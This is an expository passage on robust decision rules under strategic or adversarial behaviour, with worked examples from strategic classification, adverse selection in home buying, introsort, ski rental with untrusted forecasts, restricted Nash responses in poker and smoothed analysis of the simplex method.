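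An institution that doesn't know how hard it is for people to adapt can still learn from their responses if it accounts for adaptation when measuring its own performance. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) compares the institution's losses with those of the best fixed rule in hindsight, including how people would have responded to that rule. Ordinary external regret instead holds people's behaviour fixed. By this measure, the school with a threshold of 65 has no regret, because no other threshold would have done better on the scores that applicants actually showed.

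### When manipulation is informative

Faking can also make the institution's task easier, if the people it wants are the ones who can fake most easily. Suppose every applicant has a real score of 50, so the real scores don't show who is capable. Acceptance is again worth 10 units of effort, but each extra point takes capable applicants 1 unit and the others 2. If the school sets the threshold at 57, capable applicants put in 7 units and get in, while the others would need 14 and don't try. The school can then tell the two groups apart perfectly.

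Every capable applicant spends 7 on points whose only value is to show that the applicant is capable. A threshold just above 55 would separate the two groups at the lowest cost. The economist Michael Spence used this kind of argument in 1973 to explain why employers might value education even if it taught nothing useful.

If the less capable applicants could raise their scores more easily, the same threshold would admit them and reject the more capable ones. The robust method of Björkegren and colleagues allows for both possibilities. It gives a manipulable behaviour more weight if the people who can easily change it tend to have high values of the target, and less weight if they tend to have low values. In a simulation in their appendix, manipulation improved even the standard rule.

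People may also respond to a rule by improving. A pupil who studies for an exam raises their score and learns something, whereas buying books and not reading them changes only the measurement. Both may look the same in the institution's data. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* accepts that a burden on qualified people may be justified if the same rule leads others to become qualified.

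### Choosing what to bring

People can also exploit a rule just by choosing which cases to bring to it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how this could ruin a market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on the market gets worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. Economists call this adverse selection.

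A company that buys homes at prices set by a formula faces the same problem. Suppose the true values of the homes it values at $300,000 are spread evenly between $270,000 and $330,000, and the owners know what their own homes are worth. If the company offers $300,000 for each, only the owners of homes worth less than that accept. The homes it buys are worth $285,000 on average, so it loses an average of $15,000 on each, even though the formula is right on average over the whole set.

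If the company refits its formula to the homes it has bought, it will offer $285,000. It will then get only homes worth less than that, which average $277,500, so it will still lose money. Each lower offer drives away the owners of the most valuable remaining homes, and no offer above $270,000 breaks even.

Keeping the formula secret doesn't help, because the owners only compare the offer with what they know about the home. Using features that are hard to fake doesn't help either, because every fact the owners report is true.

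Sales can still happen if the sellers gain something besides the price. Suppose each owner would accept $20,000 less than the home is worth in order to sell quickly. The company now makes money at any offer between $250,000 and $290,000, and makes the most at $270,000. At that price it buys the third of the homes that are worth less than $290,000 and makes an average of $10,000 on each.

A more accurate formula would help the company more than a lower offer. If the true values ranged only from $290,000 to $310,000, the company could offer $290,000 for every home. All the owners would accept, and it would still make an average of $10,000 per home on three times as many homes. The company therefore has a reason to buy only standard houses that are easy to value, or to inspect each home before paying. Either would reduce the owner's advantage in knowing what the home is worth.

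## Rules that limit the worst case and keep most of the typical-case performance

The home-buying company could use its formula for standard houses and pay for an inspection when a house is unusual. Computer scientists have designed many algorithms that similarly use a fast rule on the cases where it works and a slower, safer method on the rest. These designs come with a proven limit on the loss, unlike adversarial training, which made KataGo better at stopping known attacks but left it open to new ones. For some problems, theorists can also calculate how much the limit reduces typical-case performance.

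### Introsort

The sorting method heapsort has a running time that never grows faster than *n* log *n*, whatever order the items arrive in, so an adversary can't force it to make *n*² comparisons as they can with quicksort. But on ordinary lists, heapsort usually takes two to five times as long as quicksort.

Musser's *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms* (1997) combines quicksort and heapsort in a program called introsort. It starts as quicksort and counts how many rounds of splitting have led to the piece of the list it is working on. If the count reaches 2 log₂ *n*, with the logarithm rounded down, it sorts that piece with heapsort. For 100,000 items, the limit is 32 rounds. Perfect pivots would need about 17, so the limit leaves room for ordinary bad luck in choosing pivots.

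The limit keeps the total time proportional to *n* log *n*. Each round compares each item with at most one pivot, so 32 rounds on 100,000 items take at most about 3.2 million comparisons. The pieces left for heapsort don't overlap, so sorting all of them stays within heapsort's time bound for the whole list.

On random lists of about a million items, introsort needed almost exactly as many operations as quicksort, while heapsort needed over four times as many. On a list of 100,000 items built to produce bad pivots, quicksort took 172 seconds and introsort took 0.83.

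An adversary can still slow introsort down. On such lists it is slightly slower than plain heapsort, because it wastes 32 rounds before switching. Musser also describes "two-faced" lists, which are bad for exactly as many rounds as the limit allows and random after that, so introsort abandons quicksort just when quicksort would have become fast again. The sort can take a few times as long as normal, but that factor doesn't grow with the list. Against McIlroy's adversary, sorting a million items would take fewer than 100 million comparisons instead of 250 billion.

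Musser thought the protection might be useful even without an adversary. Lists that trigger quicksort's worst case have a simple pattern, so a short program can produce them. Under a distribution that gives more weight to lists that short programs can produce, quicksort's average time also grows as *n*².

This design needs a sign of failure that appears in time and a safe method that can take over. For quicksort, the number of rounds is an unusually good sign, because quicksort can't be slow without going through many of them. If the sign were merely correlated with failure, an adversary might find cases that cause the failure without the sign. Switching to heapsort is also easy, because it can sort the partly sorted list that quicksort leaves.

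Many rules have no such sign. KataGo often detected the threat to its ring too late, and a lender learns that a loan was bad only after lending the money. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an error revealed late can help with analysis afterwards but can't guide the decision itself.

### Renting skis with an unreliable forecast

A user who can't detect a rule's failure in time can still limit in advance how much they rely on it. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for *b*, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. If it lasts *x* days, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of *b* and *x*.

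Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent for *b* − 1 days and buy on day *b*. This never costs more than twice the minimum. If *b* is 10, the skier pays at most 19 (9 to rent and 10 to buy), which is 1.9 times the minimum of 10.

Suppose the skier has a forecast of *y* days but doesn't know how reliable it is. A skier who trusts it fully buys on the first day if *y* is at least *b*, and otherwise never buys. This is ideal if the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 5 days and the season lasts 100, the skier pays 100 in rent instead of 10 to buy.

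Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, judge a rule by two numbers:

- consistency: the highest ratio of the rule's cost to the minimum cost when the forecast is right
- robustness: the highest such ratio when the forecast may be wrong by any amount

Lower is better for both. Their rule has a parameter *λ* between 0 and 1, and a smaller *λ* means more trust in the forecast. The skier buys at the start of day *λb* if *y* is at least *b*, and at the start of day *b*/*λ* otherwise, rounding up in both cases. There are four possibilities:

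- **Long forecast, right.** The skier pays at most *b* + *λb*, and the minimum is *b*. The ratio is at most 1 + *λ*.
- **Long forecast, wrong.** The worst season ends on the day the skier buys. The cost is again at most *b* + *λb*, but the minimum is only about *λb*, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/*λ*.
- **Short forecast, right.** The skier rents throughout, which is the cheapest option.
- **Short forecast, wrong.** The worst season lasts at least until day *b*/*λ*. The skier pays at most *b* + *b*/*λ* when the minimum is *b*, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/*λ*.

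The rule therefore has a consistency of 1 + *λ* and a robustness of 1 + 1/*λ*. With *b* = 10 and *λ* = 0.5, the skier buys on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one. The table compares the costs.

| Forecast | Actual season | Minimum cost | Ignore the forecast | *λ* = 0.5 | Trust it fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | As forecast | 10 | 19 | 14 | 10 |
| 10 days or more | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
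| 8 days | 8 days | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 days | 20 days | 10 | 19 | 29 | 20 |
| 8 days | 100 days | 10 | 19 | 29 | 100 |

When a forecast of a long season is right, the skier pays 14 instead of 19. An adversary who makes the forecast wrong can push the ratio to 2.8 after a forecast of a long season and 2.9 after a forecast of a short one, compared with 1.9 for a skier who ignores forecasts. If the adversary ends the season on day 5 with probability *q* after a forecast of a long season, the rule still costs 14, while ignoring the forecast costs 19 − 14*q* on average. The rule is therefore cheaper as long as *q* is below about 36%.

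These guarantees limit ratios, and the comparison changes if we measure regret, the amount wasted. When the forecast is for a long season, a skier who buys on the first day wastes at most 9, which happens if the season lasts one day. A skier who waits until day 5 to buy can also waste 9, if the season ends that day, so hedging doesn't reduce the largest possible waste. Hedging matters much more when the forecast is for a short season, because a skier who trusts that forecast fully keeps renting and could waste any amount.

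### The cost of trusting a forecast

No deterministic rule can improve on this trade-off in general, as Wei and Zhang (2020) prove in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*. For example, suppose skis cost 10, the forecast is 100 days, and the skier wants to pay at most 14 if the forecast is right. They must then buy by day 5. The adversary ends the season on the day they buy. If they buy on day 5, they pay 14 when the minimum is 5, and buying earlier makes the ratio worse. So no rule with a consistency of 1.4 can have a robustness below 2.8. For expensive skis, the same argument shows that a consistency of 1 + *λ* requires a robustness of at least 1 + 1/*λ*.

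Choosing the purchase day at random improves both consistency and robustness, provided the adversary sets the length of the season before seeing which day was drawn. With expensive skis and *λ* = 0.5, the randomised rule of Kumar and colleagues has consistency of about 1.27 and robustness of about 2.54, compared with 1.5 and 3 for the deterministic rule. Wei and Zhang proved that this trade-off is also the best possible.

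Fully trusting a prediction is less dangerous in some other problems. Suppose one machine must process two jobs of unknown length, and the goal is to minimise the sum of their finishing times. If the machine divides its time equally between unfinished jobs, the sum is at most 4/3 of the minimum. If it instead first runs the job predicted to be shorter, the sum is the minimum when the prediction is right and at most twice the minimum when it is wrong.

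Even a rule with the best possible trade-off may do worse than necessary on particular forecasts. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows this for the ski rule. After a short forecast, buying on day 10 instead of day 20 costs the same if the forecast is right, and it lowers the highest possible cost from 29 to 19.

They also improve the rule for forecasts slightly longer than *b*. After a forecast of 12 days, the skier can rent for 12 days and buy on day 13. This costs 12 if the forecast is right and 22 at worst, so the ratios are 1.2 and 2.2 instead of 1.4 and 2.8. But if the season lasts just one day longer than forecast, the cost jumps from 12 to 22. An adversary who can change the season's length only slightly could exploit this. Li and colleagues study a different problem, accepting one of a series of offers, and design rules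 that keep their good performance when the forecast error is no larger than a chosen size.

A forecast can also give a probability for each possible length of season. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures how much more a rule costs on average than the best rule for the true probabilities. If a rule, even a randomised one, keeps this loss at most proportional to √*b* when the forecast is right, its loss must be at least proportional to *b* log *b* when the forecast is wrong enough. Raising the price *b* from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √*b* by 10 and *b* log *b* by 200.

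In all these rules, the skier decides how far to trust the forecast before learning how good it is. Zhao and colleagues point out that changing that level of trust later requires an observable sign of the error and a separate proof. A good record isn't enough, since an adversary could supply accurate forecasts for years before a false one. The robustness guarantee still holds in the season of the false forecast, because it assumes nothing about where the forecast came from.

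### Exploiting an opponent at limited risk

A poker player with a model of the opponent faces a similar choice. The best response to the model wins the most if the model is right, but may lose heavily if it is wrong. An equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, but it may win little from a weak opponent.

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) proposed a compromise called restricted Nash response. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play however it likes. The player doesn't see which is happening. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is the restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* = 0 and a best response to the model when *p* = 1.

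The earlier rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows the restricted responses to this player.

| *p* | Response | Winnings per round if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each throw a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
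| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle response keeps two-thirds of the winnings and cuts exploitability to a third. It sometimes plays rock, which beats scissors if the opponent switches to it.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy can win more against the model than the restricted response does without also being more exploitable. In the modified game, the opponent exploits the player as much as possible whenever it is free to choose. If another strategy won more against the model without being more exploitable, it would do better in that game, and the restricted response would not be an equilibrium strategy. The method limits the worst case and then does as well as possible under a guess, so it is a version of the Hodges-Lehmann compromise.

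They tested it on two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. They built models of seven programs and chose *p* for each so that the response's exploitability was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Folding every hand loses 750. Each response then played the program it was designed for and seven others. The table gives each response's average winnings in the same unit.

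| Modelled program | Best response: modelled program | Best response: other seven | Restricted response: modelled program | Restricted response: other seven | Near-equilibrium strategy: modelled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

A60 was a failed attempt at an exploitive program and was very easy to beat. The restricted response won only about a quarter as much from it as the best response did, but it roughly broke even against the other seven opponents, while the best response lost heavily to them. The near-equilibrium strategy won an average of 51 from those seven. Compared with that strategy, the restricted response to A60 won an average of 44 less from the seven and 489 more from A60. With these opponents, the restricted response is the better choice if A60 plays more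 than about 8% of the hands.

The opponent isn't known in advance, so the researchers also had a learning program choose among four such responses during play. This program won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did against two competition programs for which it had no models. A version that chose among best responses instead did poorly.

The limit of 100 applies to a simplified game that groups similar hands, and Johanson and colleagues caution that exploitability in the full game may differ. Lisý and Bowling later measured no-limit programs and found that most of the programs' losses came from grouping hands, which supports this caution.

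### Smoothed analysis

The methods above change the rule, but some rules with terrible worst cases do well in practice without any change. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a standard between the average and the worst case that helps to explain why. An adversary picks the input, and then small random errors change it slightly. If *T(x)* is the running time on input *x*, then

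smoothed running time = max over *x* of E[*T(x + σg)*],

where *g* is a list of independent normal errors, scaled to the size of the numbers in *x*, and *σ* sets how large they are. As *σ* shrinks to zero, this becomes the worst case. When *σ* is large enough for the errors to swamp the input, it becomes an average over random inputs.

Suppose a program receives a number between 0 and 1. In the worst case, when the number is within a billionth of a certain bad value, it takes a million steps. Otherwise it takes ten. If the adversary submits the bad value but noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is added, the input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of staying within a billionth of that value, and the program takes about 10.8 steps on average. The noise wouldn't help much if the bad region were a hundredth wide, because the input would almost always stay inside it. A good smoothed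 running time therefore means that bad inputs are rare around every possible input.

The simplex method does well by this standard. The solutions allowed by a linear program's constraints form a many-sided solid, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the result. On the problems that Klee and Minty constructed, it takes exponentially many steps. Spielman and Teng explain that random errors make very flat corners unlikely, so the method should usually make reasonable progress at each corner. They proved that the smoothed running time of one version is at most a polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/*σ*.

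Earlier researchers had shown that the simplex method is fast on average for random problems, but real problems may look nothing like random ones. The smoothed result covers the neighbourhood of every problem, including unusual ones. Most real data contains measurement and rounding errors, so a user would probably have to be unlucky to meet a bad case. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), the mathematician Sophie Huiberts says of the method that "nobody's seen it not be fast".

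The result gives no protection against an adversary who controls the input exactly. That adversary can submit one of Klee and Minty's problems with no error, which makes *σ* zero. Spielman and Teng also note that the known bad examples stay bad under exponentially small errors.

A user could deliberately add noise to the problem after receiving it. The noise would protect the user much as the secret draw does in universal hashing, but the program would be solving a slightly different problem. This may not matter if an approximate answer is enough. However, the noise can also make a problem unsolvable. For example, the constraints "*x* is at most 1" and "*x* is at least 1" allow exactly one solution, and a small change to either may leave none.

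The noise must also come after the adversary's choice. Aaronson's *The converse of smoothed analysis* discusses a question from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that reverses this order. A long list of clauses, the constraints that make up a SAT formula, is drawn at random, and an adversary then deletes any it chooses. Allan Sly sketched a proof that if the number of clauses grows slightly faster than the number of variables, the adversary can almost always leave a formula equivalent to any SAT formula on a smaller set of variables. The problem is then NP-hard again, even though every clause was drawn at random.

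A user who expects hostile inputs can apply the design of introsort to linear programs. Interior-point methods solve these problems in polynomial time even in the worst case, and they are competitive with the simplex method in practice. A program could run the simplex method for up to the interior-point method's guaranteed maximum time, then switch to the interior-point method if it hadn't finished. Ordinary problems would finish before the switch, and the worst case would take at most about twice that maximum.
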